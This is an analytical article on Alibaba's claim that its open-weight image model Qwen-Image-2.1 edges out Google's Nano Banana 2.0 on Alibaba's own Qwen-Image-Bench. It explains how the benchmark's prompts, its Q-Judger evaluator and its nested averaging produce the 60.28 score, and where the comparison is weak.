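# Qwen-Image-2.1's results on Qwen-Image-Bench against Nano Banana 2.0 and other image models

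## The September 2026 release and its claim

Qwen-Image-2.1 is an image model from Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It generates images from written descriptions and edits existing ones, and anyone can download it. Alibaba released it in September 2026 and reported a score of 60.28 out of 100 on Qwen-Image-Bench, a test Alibaba had published in May. Google's Nano Banana 2.0, which is not available to download, scored 59.82, or 0.46 points lower. At launch, nobody outside Alibaba had evaluated Qwen-Image-2.1.

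### How a text-to-image model works

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Qwen-Image-2.1 is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise, like television static, and removes a little of it at a time until a picture remains. This usually takes dozens of steps, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed copies of open models, gives 40 steps as the baseline for Qwen-Image-2.1 in its guide, *Qwen-Image-2.1*.

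The network learns to remove noise by practising on pictures that its developers have spoiled on purpose. In one common version of the method, they take a training picture *x* and some random noise *ε* of the same size and mix them:

z = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

At t = 0 the picture is intact, and at t = 1 only noise is left. The network receives the mixture z, the value of t and the picture's caption, and it has to predict ε − x, the direction from the picture towards the noise. Once it can do that reasonably well, the software can run the process backwards. It starts with pure noise at t = 1, takes a small step opposite to the predicted direction, then gets a new prediction from the network and steps again. The prompt replaces the caption and guides every step. The starting noise comes from a random number generator, and changing the generator's starting value (the "seed") gives a different picture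 for the same prompt. A model's score on any test is therefore a score for the particular pictures it generated in that test.

The network that removes the noise works with two others. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that the denoising network can use. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, converts between full-size pictures and a much smaller compressed form. Denoising takes place in the compressed form because working on every pixel would be slow, and the VAE then converts the result back into a full-size picture.

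All of these networks consist of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. A model has open weights if its developer posts those numbers for download. People can then run the model on their own machines, inspect it or retrain it. With a closed model, they send a prompt to the company's servers and get a picture back.

### What Alibaba put out

Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1 on or shortly before 20 September 2026. According to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026), the model both generates and edits images, and can combine up to ten reference images in a single picture. It can also produce images with transparent backgrounds, which designers need for logos and cut-outs, and its native output is 2K, or roughly 2,000 pixels on a side. The weights are on Hugging Face and ModelScope, two sites where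 developers share models.

Most of that list doesn't affect the comparison with Google, because Qwen-Image-Bench tests only text-to-image generation. Editing well or accepting ten reference images doesn't raise a model's score, though someone choosing a tool for design work might care more about those features than about the score.

Qwen-Image-2.1 comes under a research licence, and companies that want to build products on it need a separate commercial licence from Alibaba, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1* (2026). Qwen released a later variant, Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, under the same research licence. These terms are more restrictive than those of the first Qwen-Image, which Alibaba released under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use. The French article *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images* reported that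 some observers noticed the change. TechNode calls the model "open-source", but that term normally implies freedom to use the software commercially, so "open weights" is more accurate. The restriction matters little for testing, because the licence allows research.

### What "7B" counts

Nearly every report gave the model's size as seven billion parameters (7B), which counts only one of its three networks, the one that removes the noise. That network is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies chatbots, and it has 32 layers, each of which is one round of processing. TechNode correctly attributed the seven billion parameters to the model's "visual generation component".

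The text encoder that runs beside the generator is the larger model. Unsloth identifies it as the 8B version of Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba language model that can also take in images. A user who runs Qwen-Image-2.1 is therefore running about 15 billion parameters, plus the VAE. Unsloth's 8-bit copy of the model takes up 7.26 gigabytes, which at one byte per parameter is enough to hold the generator but not the eight-billion-parameter encoder. According to the download page for another compressed format, Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*, the file is "the denoiser only" and users must download the VAE and text encoder as well.

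The "7B" figure can still be correct as a count of the generator alone, and Alibaba seems to have counted its first image model the same way. Willison's *Qwen-Image* (2025) gives that model's size as 20 billion parameters and its download as 53.97 gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, a common format for such releases, 20 billion parameters fill 40 gigabytes. The remaining 14 gigabytes would fit a language model of about seven billion parameters. If that estimate is right, the generator shrank to about a third of its size between the first model and Qwen-Image-2.1, while the total a user has to load fell from perhaps 27 billion parameters to 15 billion, a large but proportionally smaller reduction.

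The model is small enough to run on home computers. Martindale (2026) reports in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* that it can run on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and make a picture in under 30 seconds. Unsloth estimates that the most compressed copies of the model need only 11 gigabytes. For a 24-gigabyte card, it suggests starting with one of those copies at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a quarter of the area of the model's native square format.

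Compression changes the images slightly. Unsloth measured the change with LPIPS, a score for how different two images look, where 0 means no visible difference. The average was 0.064 for one 8-bit format (INT8) and 0.112 for another (FP8). Settings also differ between programs. For the standard software, Unsloth recommends 40 steps and turning off "guidance", a setting that makes the image follow the prompt more closely. For a popular alternative, it lists 20 steps with guidance set to 6. These differences are not unusual for an open model, but anyone who tries to reproduce the 60.28 score with a compressed copy may be testing a slightly different system from the one Alibaba scored.

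### Alibaba's other image models

Alibaba's line of Qwen image models was thirteen months old in September 2026. Qwen (2025) announced the first Qwen-Image on 4 August 2025 and presented it mainly as a model that could draw legible text, including several lines or whole paragraphs. Image models had long been bad at this. Qwen also promised precise editing.

Qwen-Image-2.0 followed in February 2026. It already had a seven-billion-parameter generator and combined generation and editing in one model, the two traits that the September coverage treated as news. According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, it accepts instructions of up to 1,000 tokens (word fragments), enough to specify a whole slide or comic page, and it clearly outperformed the earlier Qwen-Image models in human evaluations. The Decoder reports that its developers trained it in six stages, raising the resolution from 256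 to 2,048 pixels. The ratio of generation data to editing data was nine to one early in training and seven to three by the later stages. The developers also produced a faster version that needs four steps instead of the full model's 40.

Alibaba at first offered Qwen-Image-2.0 only by invitation through its cloud service, with no download. The Decoder thought in February that open weights were probably on the way, while a commenter on the technical report's Hugging Face page put the odds at 50/50. Qwen-Image-2.1 has a generator of the same size and handles the same combination of tasks, and Alibaba posted its weights. It may well share much of the earlier model's training recipe, though that is a guess based on the similarities between the two models.

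Alibaba had already announced Qwen-Image-3.0 in July 2026, two months before Qwen-Image-2.1 came out, but without releasing weights or benchmark scores. Qwen-Image-2.1, which edged past Nano Banana 2.0 on Alibaba's test, was therefore the company's newest downloadable image model but not its newest overall. When Alibaba announced Qwen-Image-3.0, outsiders could not tell how it would score on the same test.

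### Nano Banana 2.0

"Nano Banana" is Google's popular name for its Gemini image models. Alibaba's comparison uses Nano Banana 2.0, which Google writes as "Nano Banana 2" and officially calls Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. It dates from February 2026. "Flash" is Google's label for models built to be fast and cheap. Google also sells a heavier image model, Nano Banana Pro, so a model that beats Nano Banana 2.0 does not necessarily beat Google's best.

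Nano Banana 2.0 is a closed model, available through Google's apps or its paid API. Google has not published its parameter count, so how Qwen-Image-2.1 compares with it in size is unknown. This weakens the contrast that much of the coverage drew between a tiny open model and a giant closed one, though Qwen-Image-2.1 is certainly small next to Alibaba's own 20-billion-parameter model of 2025.

Nano Banana 2.0's closed weights also make its score harder to check. A researcher who doubts Qwen-Image-2.1's 60.28 can download the model, fix the seed and settings, and generate the images again. To check Nano Banana 2.0's 59.82, the researcher has to send the prompts to Google and trust that the service still runs the model Alibaba tested.

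### How the press reported it

TechNode's short item relayed Qwen's fairly modest stated aim of balancing image quality, running efficiency and cost, and left out the benchmark. The German technology site heise online did much the same in *Qwen-Image-2.1* (2026), which put the transparency feature in the headline and then covered local editing and reference images.

Other outlets led with the comparison to Nano Banana 2.0. Martindale's headline for the hardware site Tom's Hardware presents it as Alibaba's "claim" that its model beats Nano Banana 2.0, and the article's description adds that the claim concerns the company's "internal benchmarks". Both qualifications are fair, but the second half of the headline omits them, stating that "benchmarks show" the model is competitive with OpenAI's and Meta's. "Beats" is also a strong word for a difference of less than half a point on a 100-point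 scale.

The gen-ai.news summary of a report by The Decoder hedges with "claims" in its headline and "reportedly" in its text. It says the model matched or surpassed several closed rivals on "standard image generation benchmarks", but "standard" is a mistake, because readers would naturally take it to mean tests that the whole field shares. The 60.28 score that put Qwen-Image-2.1 ahead of Google's model came from Qwen-Image-Bench, a four-month-old test from the same company that made Qwen-Image-2.1.

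## What the benchmark asks image models to do

Alibaba built Qwen-Image-Bench because its developers thought older tests no longer distinguished between strong image models. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Qwen-Image-Bench* that the leading models can now draw more or less what a prompt describes, so they all get similar scores on tests of that skill. They think the differences that matter to artists and designers are in whether a picture gets the real world right and whether it succeeds as creative work.

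GenEval, from 2023, is typical of the tests Li and colleagues want to replace. It focuses on objects and their properties, and a detector (a program that finds and labels things in a picture) checks whether the requested items are there. T2I-CompBench tests similar basic skills, with prompts that average about 13 tokens. DPG-Bench uses denser prompts, but Li and colleagues say that even such tests usually stop at 80 to 160 tokens, too few for the detail in a real design brief. In its *Qwen-Image Technical Report* of August 2025, Alibaba itself used GenEval, DPG-Bench and a third test, OneIG-Bench, to measure how well the first Qwen-Image generated pictures.

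Li and colleagues also complain of "benchmark drift", in which a test's automatic scores agree less with human judgement as image models improve. They object to using a general-purpose AI model as the only judge, since any bias in that model directly affects the scores. Their alternative is Q-Judger, a judge model trained on the ratings of art-school graduates.

### Five pillars and 56 facets

The benchmark divides image-making into five broad areas, or pillars. These split into 23 sub-capabilities and then into 56 facets, each with its own question for Q-Judger to answer about the picture. Qwen lists them all on Q-Judger's download page:

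| Pillar | Sub-capabilities, with their facets |
|---|---|
| Quality (6 facets) | Realism: physical logic, material texture. Detail: noise, edge clarity, naturalness. Resolution: resolution. |
| Aesthetics (6) | Composition. Color harmony. Lighting: lighting and atmosphere. Anatomical portraiture: anatomical fidelity. Emotional expression. Style control. |
| Alignment (16) | Scene: virtual scene, real-world scene. Layout: 2D space, 3D space. Attributes: color, size, shape, quantity, facial expression, material properties. Relations: containment, composition relationship, difference/similarity. Actions: full-body action, contact interaction, non-contact interaction. |
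| Real-world Fidelity (8) | Fairness: social bias, cultural fairness. Safety and compliance. World knowledge: animals, objects, information visualization, temporal characteristics, cultural elements. |
| Creative Generation (20) | Imagination. Logical resolution. Feature matching. Visual storytelling: angles, shot sizes, composition, camera/lens style, cinematic style, comic creation, storyboard creation. Text rendering: font, text layout, text accuracy, cross-lingual generation. Design applications: fashion styling and the design of art, games, graphics, products and spaces. |

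Quality covers faults that could spoil almost any picture. For physical logic, Q-Judger checks whether gravity, reflections and shadows are realistic and whether objects look stable. For naturalness, it checks for the plastic or greasy sheen that often shows a picture was made by AI.

Aesthetics mostly covers composition, colour, light and mood. It also includes anatomical fidelity, which means that the face, skeleton and limbs are correctly proportioned and joined, and that the skin has pores and fine lines. Style control measures how well the picture captures a style named in the prompt, such as Van Gogh's brushwork.

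Alignment is the pillar closest to the older tests. Q-Judger compares the picture with the prompt point by point, checking, for example, that the number of objects is right and that they are to the left or right as requested. If the prompt has people or things touching, contact interaction covers whether the contact looks natural. A hand should close around a cup, not merge with it.

Real-world Fidelity is the pillar that tests a model's knowledge. A picture of a historical period needs the right clothes and technology, and a picture of a real product needs the right shape and logo. An information visualization must present an abstract or scientific idea accurately and in a way viewers can understand. The pillar also covers social bias, such as assigning a profession to one gender by default, and prohibited content, such as pornography or hate symbols.

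Creative Generation has more facets than any other pillar. Text accuracy requires legible writing with no garbled or misspelled words. Cross-lingual generation requires the model to translate text as instructed and write the result correctly in the picture. Other facets concern a poster's layout, a product's grip, the number of panels in a storyboard or the visual style of a particular film director. The name is a little misleading, because most of these facets measure how skillfully the model carries out instructions. Only the imagination facet's question mentions originality.

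Li and colleagues call every facet "atomic and unambiguous", but some don't quite fit that description. Anatomical fidelity covers both bones and skin, and a picture could easily pass on one and fail on the other. Style control, under Aesthetics, is hard to tell apart from art design, under Creative Generation, because both concern whether the picture shows the artistic style the prompt requires. A model that imitates styles well can therefore earn credit for it in two pillars.

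The results Li and colleagues published in May support their argument about creative work. Across the 18 models they tested, the variance of scores (a measure of their spread) was more than 11 times as large on Creative Generation as on Quality. Their argument about factual realism is weaker. They write that models differ most on two pillars, Creative Generation and Real-world Fidelity. But on the Chinese prompts, the best and worst models are about 14 points apart on Real-world Fidelity and 18 points apart on Alignment, which covers the ordinary prompt-following that strong models had supposedly mastered.

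The make-up of Real-world Fidelity probably explains this. Two of its three sub-capabilities are fairness and safety, on which nearly every model scored close to 60. Scores on the third, world knowledge, vary much more, from 21 to 53, but Alibaba averages all three into one pillar score, which dilutes the difference.

### How Alibaba wrote the prompts

Professional artists and designers set the scope of the prompts for the two newer pillars, Real-world Fidelity and Creative Generation, by choosing 17 fields of application based on real creative work. The aim was for every prompt to resemble a paid job.

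The developers began each prompt by choosing at least three facets to test, from at least three pillars where possible. They balanced their choices so that every facet and every pillar would come up about equally often. These two goals conflict, because Creative Generation has 20 facets and Quality only six. Most prompts test more than the minimum, as Li and colleagues also describe each prompt as covering more than four facets. If the average were five, each facet would be a target in about 90 of the 1,000 prompts. A model's score on a single facet may therefore depend on far fewer pictures than its overall score.

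Two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.2, then drafted the prompt in English and Chinese. They had to include notes with each draft on how it tested every chosen facet. For physical logic, for instance, the notes had to identify the part of the scene that would test it.

Artists reviewed the drafts. They could discard prompts that were trivial, ambiguous or unlikely to separate good models from bad ones, and they rewrote prompts that tested a facet only weakly. They also checked the notes against the question for each facet. This review presumably improved the prompts, but discarding those on which models would do equally well makes the differences between models look larger than they would on a random sample of users' requests.

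In the last step, a language model wrote longer versions of prompts, adding detail to the scene while keeping the meaning. The developers then matched the facets to the text again, and a longer version could gain up to five more facets. The cutoff between short and long prompts is 70 characters in Chinese and 235 in English.

The finished set has 500 short and 500 long prompts, each in both languages. The short prompts represent beginners, who tend to type brief descriptions, and the long ones represent professionals with detailed requirements. The threshold for a long prompt is 235 characters, or only about 40 English words, so a prompt can count as long and still be shorter than the 80 to 160 tokens that Li and colleagues consider inadequate in earlier tests. Many of the long prompts may be well over the threshold, though. Li and colleagues don't state whether the 500 long prompts are expansions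 of the 500 short ones. If they are, the test contains about 500 distinct scenes rather than 1,000.

Each prompt exists in Chinese and English, so a model can have two overall scores, one for each language. The 59.82 in Alibaba's September comparison matches Nano Banana 2.0's May score on the Chinese prompts. Nano Banana 2.0 scored 59.6 on the English prompts. The test has no prompts in other languages, so its scores are little evidence of how a model would handle a request in Spanish or Arabic.

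### Two prompts from the test

*Beyond Basic Generation*, a paper from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, includes six of the prompts along with the facets they target. One is for a pixel-style screenshot of a role-playing game. The image must show a town with a fountain, a weapon shop, an inn and three characters, and a simple display in the upper left corner with the text "HP 100/100, Gold 250".

This prompt targets seven facets from four pillars. Game design, art design and text accuracy belong to Creative Generation, while 2D space and composition relationship (whether the parts form a coherent whole) belong to Alignment. Style control and resolution come from the other two pillars. A model could draw a charming town and still fail on text accuracy by garbling the text on the display, or on 2D space by putting the display in the wrong corner. For game design, Q-Judger has to consider whether the props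 and display would be usable in a real game.

The example also shows that a fixed checklist can fit a prompt poorly. The resolution question is whether the image is high-definition and free of visible pixelation, but this prompt is for pixel art, so Q-Judger has to distinguish the style's deliberate blocks from pixelation caused by poor image quality. The prompt also specifies three characters, but quantity is not among its seven target facets. Q-Judger may still score the image on quantity because it goes through all 56 facets for every image.

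Another prompt describes a candid photograph backstage at a fashion show, where a stylist is tightening a model's corset and pinning on a cape in front of a mirror with its lights on. The image must show accurate hands, realistic tension between the pins and the fabric, and a believable reflection that forms a second image within the picture. The target facets are fashion styling, contact interaction, art design, camera/lens style, composition and physical logic. The hands and pins test contact interaction, and the mirror tests physical logic.

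The English version of the fashion prompt has roughly 430 characters, which counts as long. A short prompt can target just as many facets. One of the six prompts has fewer than 160 characters and describes an afternoon café in the style of Monet, with loose brushstrokes and trembling light. It also has six target facets, including color harmony, emotional expression and style control. The short prompt leaves far more for the model to fill in, such as who is in the café and where they sit.

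### What the test leaves out

Qwen-Image-Bench has no editing tasks. The model gets only a written prompt, and Q-Judger then sees the prompt and the finished picture.

Scoring an edit takes more information. According to *Image Quality Evaluation Metrics*, part of the manual for the image-model toolkit DiffSynth-Studio, the UnifiedReward Edit metric needs the editing instruction, the original picture and the edited one. With only the edited picture, a judge could see that a jacket is red but not whether the model had also changed the wearer's face.

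The lack of editing tasks is a large omission for Qwen-Image-2.1, because much of what Alibaba advertises is editing. 杨 (2026) reported in *Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro 和 Turbo API 上线千问 AI 平台*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that users can circle or brush over the part of a picture they want to change, or supply a separate mask that marks it. Alibaba also says the model is better at preserving a person's identity in edited portraits, and the lettering, texture and shape of products in edited advertising pictures. The 60.28 score does not cover any of these abilities or the use of reference images.

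The omission is also odd given the benchmark's purpose. Li and colleagues say they modelled the taxonomy on the stages of professional work, which they describe as ideation, styling and iterative refinement. Refinement normally means changing parts of an existing picture, but this test gives models no chance to revise. The researchers list interactive editing and video as future extensions. Separate editing tests already exist, and Alibaba used three of them (GEdit, ImgEdit and GSO) to evaluate the first Qwen-Image in 2025.

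Transparent backgrounds earn no credit either, since none of the 56 facets concerns them. The native 2K output that TechNode mentions can count toward only one facet, for which Q-Judger checks whether a picture looks high-definition. The question for that facet sets no minimum number of pixels.

Qwen-Image-Bench doesn't score speed or cost. The result would not change if identical pictures took ten minutes each instead of Martindale's figure of under 30 seconds. The faster Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo needs eight denoising steps, according to 杨, against 40 for the full model. Testing Turbo on the benchmark would show how much quality it loses by taking fewer steps, but not how much time it saves.

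## How an image becomes a score

To score a model on Qwen-Image-Bench, a tester has the model generate a picture for each of the benchmark's 1,000 prompts. The tester then makes a file listing each picture's prompt number, prompt text and location on the computer. A script that Li and colleagues released scores the pictures without anyone having to look at them. It passes them to Q-Judger, turns Q-Judger's marks into points and averages the points into an overall score.

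### How Alibaba trained Q-Judger

Alibaba made Q-Judger by fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B, its 27-billion-parameter model that takes in text and images. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. Q-Judger is larger than the model it scored in September, which has about 15 billion parameters.

To supply the examples, Alibaba recruited 80 annotators with degrees from art academies and backgrounds in photography, directing or fine arts. They labelled more than 130,000 prompt-picture pairs in Chinese and English. By comparison, the 18 models in the May results would have produced 36,000 pictures, at one picture per prompt in each language.

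Alibaba hid the models' names from the annotators and assigned each annotator pairs at random. At least three annotators scored each pair independently and then reviewed one another's judgements. That adds up to at least 390,000 reviews, or nearly 4,900 per annotator.

For each picture, the annotators answered a question about every facet assigned to its prompt, rather than giving a single mark for general appeal. If prompts had five assigned facets on average, the annotators marked about 650,000 combinations of picture and facet, or an average of about 11,600 pictures for each of the 56 facets. Alibaba doesn't explain how it chose the final mark if annotators still disagreed after their review.

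Alibaba contrasts these human labels with those of UniGenBench++, an earlier image test that used Google's Gemini 2.5 both as a judge and to label training data for a second judge. Q-Judger may have its own bias because it started as a Qwen model, although it ranked the 18 models in nearly the same order as human experts did.

### What Q-Judger receives and returns

Q-Judger scores a picture one pillar at a time. For each pillar, it receives the picture, the prompt, the definitions of the marks and the pillar's checklist of questions, along with an instruction to act as an expert evaluator. It returns its marks in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. For the Quality pillar, the reply might contain a 1 for physical logic and a 2 for material texture, along with marks for the other four facets. Scoring a picture on all five pillars takes five runs, so a full test can take up to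 5,000 runs.

Q-Judger writes out its reasoning before giving its marks. The reasoning and marks together can take up to 4,096 tokens per run. The script saves Q-Judger's raw output for each pillar, so testers can trace a score back to the individual marks.

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. Li and colleagues turned this randomness off for Q-Judger by setting the temperature to 0 and allowing only the most likely token. They also fixed the random seed at 42, which should have no effect without random sampling, and applied a mild penalty to repeated tokens.

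With these settings, the same picture should get the same marks every time, though small rounding differences between graphics cards or programs could change an occasional mark. Stability AI, which also develops image models, keeps a modified copy of Li and colleagues' code that runs Q-Judger on different, faster software by default. The settings apply only to the judge, so a new set of pictures from the same model can still get a different score.

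Q-Judger's marks are fairly coarse. A picture on the border between Fail and Pass for some facet gets either 0 points or 60, with nothing in between. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer method that Alibaba uses in other models that judge images. Those models score pictures from 1 to 5, and the final score is the average of the five possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one. If a model gives a 60% probability to 4 and 40% to 3, the picture gets 3.6.

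### From marks to points

The script converts each mark into points:

| Mark | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Fail (0) | A clear defect makes the picture noticeably worse | 0 |
| Pass (1) | No defect; the picture meets basic expectations | 60 |
| Excel (2) | Exceptional work, with specific strengths that Q-Judger can observe | 100 |
| N/A | The question does not apply to this picture or prompt | Left out |

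Alibaba set a Pass at 60 points because 60% is a conventional pass mark in exams. It also wanted the step from Fail to Pass to be larger than the step from Pass to Excel, reasoning that users care more about whether a picture is acceptable than whether it is excellent.

A picture with a Pass on every facet scores exactly 60, however many facets apply to it. Qwen-Image-2.1's 60.28 is just above that level, but a model can reach that score with very different mixtures of marks. If *f* is the share of marks that are Fail, *e* is the share that are Excel, and all marks count equally, then:

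score = 60 − 60·f + 40·e

A score of 60.28 would require an Excel on 0.7% of marks if the model never failed, and on 30.7% if it failed on 20% of them.

The May results suggest that real models get many Fail and many Excel marks. The best of the 18 models scored only 20.9 on anatomical fidelity, so at least 65% of its marks on that facet must have been Fail. The best score on game design was 91.8, so at least 79% of those marks must have been Excel. A score of 60.28 therefore doesn't mean that the model got 60.28% of the pictures right, or that its typical picture was merely acceptable.

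The value of a Pass can also change which of two models ranks higher. If one model fails on 10% of its marks and excels on 15%, while another fails on 30% and excels on 45%, both score 60. If a Pass earned 50 points, the second, more erratic model would lead by 57.5 to 52.5. Qwen-Image-2.1 and Nano Banana 2.0 have such close scores that a different value for a Pass could reverse their order if one is more erratic than the other.

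On some facets, a model has little chance of scoring above 60. A picture with no prohibited content passes on safety, but it is hard to imagine an exceptionally safe picture. This is probably why nearly every model scored close to 60 on safety and fairness.

### Four rounds of averaging

The script doesn't simply average all of a model's marks. It averages them in four rounds, and in each round it uses only the parts of the benchmark that are active for the picture:

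- Sub-capability score = (sum of the points for its active facets) / m, where m is the number of active facets in the sub-capability.
- Pillar score = (sum of its active sub-capability scores) / k, where k is the number of active sub-capabilities in the pillar.
- Picture score = (sum of its active pillar scores) / n, where n is the number of active pillars.
- Overall score = (sum of all picture scores) / 1,000.

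Take the pixel-art prompt for a role-playing town, and suppose that only its seven assigned facets are active. A model draws a handsome town in the right style but garbles the text in the display. Q-Judger might then give these marks:

| Pillar | Sub-capability | Marks | Sub-capability score | Pillar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Generation | Design applications | Game design: Pass (60). Art design: Excel (100). | 80 | 40 |
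| | Text rendering | Text accuracy: Fail (0). | 0 | |
| Alignment | Layout | 2D space: Pass (60). | 60 | 60 |
| | Relations | Composition relationship: Pass (60). | 60 | |
| Quality | Resolution | Resolution: Pass (60). | 60 | 60 |
| Aesthetics | Style control | Style control: Excel (100). | 100 | 100 |

The picture's score is (40 + 60 + 60 + 100) / 4 = 65. A plain average of the seven marks would be 62.9.

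Suppose the props and display were more usable, and Q-Judger gave game design an Excel instead of a Pass. Game design gains 40 points. Its sub-capability, design applications, also includes art design, so it gains half of that, or 20. Creative Generation has two active sub-capabilities, so it gains 10. The picture has four active pillars, so its score rises by 2.5, from 65 to 67.5. The overall score averages 1,000 pictures, so it rises by 0.0025.

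The same calculation works for any facet:

change in overall score = change in points / (m × k × n × 1,000)

Producing the 0.46-point lead that Alibaba reported would take 184 changes like this one, at 0.0025 points each. Other changes have larger effects. If the model had spelled the display correctly and earned a Pass on text accuracy, text rendering would have risen by 60 points, Creative Generation by 30, the picture's score by 7.5 and the overall score by 0.0075. Even replacing a picture that gets a Pass on everything with one that gets an Excel on everything adds only 0.04 points to the overall score.

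Xu and colleagues report that an extra stage of training based on human preferences raised Qwen-Image-2.0's overall score by 2.61 points, from 55.23 to 57.84. That is more than 1,000 times the effect of the change to game design, or about one such change for each picture in the test.

### Which facets count most

In the pixel-art example, style control is the only active facet in Aesthetics, so it alone determines the pillar's score. Raising it from Pass to Excel adds 10 points to the picture's score, four times as much as the same change in game design, because every active pillar has the same weight, however many active facets it contains.

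The results can be odd, as with another of Tongyi Lab's published prompts, which is for a picture of street performers in the style of Picasso's Blue Period. Its assigned facets are emotional expression, color harmony and style control in Aesthetics, naturalness in Quality, and color in Alignment. If only these five count, naturalness and color each make up a third of the picture's score, and style control makes up a ninth. A model would gain three times as much from avoiding an artificial sheen as from imitating Picasso well, though the prompt is mainly about Picasso's style.

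The full checklist has similar imbalances. If all 56 facets applied to a picture, each pillar would be worth 20% of its score. Quality has six facets and Creative Generation has 20, so a facet in Quality would usually be worth more. A facet's weight also depends on the number of sub-capabilities in its pillar. Resolution has a sub-capability to itself and would be worth 6.7% of the score. Camera angle is one of seven facets in visual storytelling and would be worth less than 0.5%, one-fourteenth as much as resolution.

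These weights don't reflect how much the models differ on each facet. In May, the 18 models differed most on text accuracy, which would make up only 0.8% of the score. Safety would make up 6.7%, although nearly all the models scored about the same on it.

Facet weights vary from image to image because some facets don't apply to every prompt. If a prompt includes camera angle but none of the other six facets in visual storytelling, camera angle alone determines that sub-capability's score. All models get the same prompts, so the weights don't automatically favour one of them, but a model benefits if it happens to be good at facets that share their pillar with few others.

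### Which facets enter the average

Alibaba's descriptions of the test conflict on which facets count as active. The published formulas include only the facets that a prompt "activates", and each prompt activates three to five pillars. But Li and colleagues' notes on Q-Judger describe averaging every facet not marked N/A.

The difference matters for the pixel-art picture, whose only assigned Quality facet is resolution. If every applicable facet counts, so do noise, edge clarity, naturalness and probably material texture. Resolution would then make up a third of the Quality score instead of all of it, and moving it from Pass to Excel would add about 3 points to the picture's score instead of 10. The arithmetic in the worked example is correct for the number of active facets used there, but the real number may be higher.

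Li and colleagues' documentation for the released code describes a file that links each prompt number to a set of "dimensions", which the script uses when it runs Q-Judger. These assignments therefore seem to affect the scoring, but the documentation doesn't specify whether the dimensions are pillars or individual facets.

In the May results, at least one pillar must have been missing for some pictures. If all five had counted for every picture, a model's overall score would equal the average of its five pillar scores. For Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, that average is 49.87, but its reported overall score is 50.81.

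The missing pillar was probably often Real-world Fidelity, where HunyuanImage 3.0 had its lowest score, 44.31. The other four pillars average 51.26. Leaving out Creative Generation instead gives 50.06, well short of the reported score. Real-world Fidelity includes safety, which Q-Judger could assess in any picture, so the pillar would rarely be missing if every applicable facet counted. This suggests that the prompt's assignments decide which pillars count.

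Within the Real-world Fidelity pillar, however, safety and fairness seem to have counted more often than they would if only assigned facets counted and Alibaba assigned all eight equally often. World knowledge accounts for five of the eight facets, and the weakest model scored 21 on it. Safety and fairness scores were about 60. Under those assumptions, the weakest model would have scored roughly 36 on the pillar, but no model scored below 43.

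The benchmark most likely combines the two methods, using the assigned facets to determine which pillars Q-Judger scores for a picture and then averaging the scores for all applicable facets in those pillars. This would also fit Q-Judger's use of one complete checklist per pillar. The explanation is inferred from published totals and assumes that Alibaba assigned facets about as evenly as it intended.

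Anyone comparing a new model with the 60.28 should use Alibaba's own script and the original prompt numbers. DiffSynth-Studio's version of the test takes only a prompt and a picture, so it has no prompt number to look up the assigned pillars. It may include pillars that Alibaba's script leaves out, which could change the overall score for the same pictures.

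## How Qwen-Image-2.1 compares with each rival

With a score of 60.28, Qwen-Image-2.1 would rank second among the models that Li and colleagues tested in May. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 is well ahead of it, and three models from Google and OpenAI are less than a point behind. The table lists Alibaba's September figure alongside the May scores on Chinese prompts. The "Lead" column is 60.28 minus the rival's score.

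| Model | Developer | Weights | Score | Lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | Closed | 64.69 | −4.41 | May |
| **Qwen-Image-2.1** | Alibaba | Open | **60.28** | | September |
| Nano Banana 2.0 | Google | Closed | 59.82 | 0.46 | May and September |
| GPT Image 1.5 | OpenAI | Closed | 59.65 | 0.63 | May |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | Closed | 59.45 | 0.83 | May |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | Alibaba | Closed | 57.84 | 2.44 | May |
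| Seedream 5.0 | ByteDance | Closed | 57.22 | 3.06 | May |
| Seedream 4.5 | ByteDance | Closed | 56.78 | 3.50 | May |
| Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | Closed | 56.21 | 4.07 | May |
| FLUX 2 Max | Black Forest Labs | Closed | 55.33 | 4.95 | May |
| FLUX 2 Pro | Black Forest Labs | Closed | 54.57 | 5.71 | May |
| GPT Image 1 | OpenAI | Closed | 54.07 | 6.21 | May |
| Qwen Image 2512 | Alibaba | Open | 52.06 | 8.22 | May |
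| Imagen 4.0 Ultra | Google | Closed | 51.99 | 8.29 | May |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Tencent | Open | 50.81 | 9.47 | May |
| Imagen 4.0 | Google | Closed | 50.29 | 9.99 | May |
| Qwen Image | Alibaba | Open | 49.23 | 11.05 | May |
| Kling Image 2.1 | Kling AI | Closed | 48.26 | 12.02 | May |
| GLM Image | Z.ai | Open | 48.19 | 12.09 | May |

Li and colleagues cite "Seedream 5.0 Lite" as their reference for Seedream 5.0, so the score may belong to a lighter version of ByteDance's model. Their reference for Kling Image 2.1 describes an online service for restyling pictures. If that service was tested, it would be at a disadvantage in generating images from written prompts.

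### Where the 59.82 comes from

The ranking depends on whether the May and September figures are comparable. The best clue is Nano Banana 2.0's score, which is the same to two decimal places in both months. Alibaba very probably reused the May figure, because generating 1,000 new images with Google's model would almost certainly have changed the average slightly.

Nano Banana 2.0's 59.82 is a score on Chinese prompts, which suggests that Qwen-Image-2.1's 60.28 is too. A developer would normally compare two models in the same language, and Alibaba could have used Nano Banana 2.0's English score instead. This is an inference from matching numbers.

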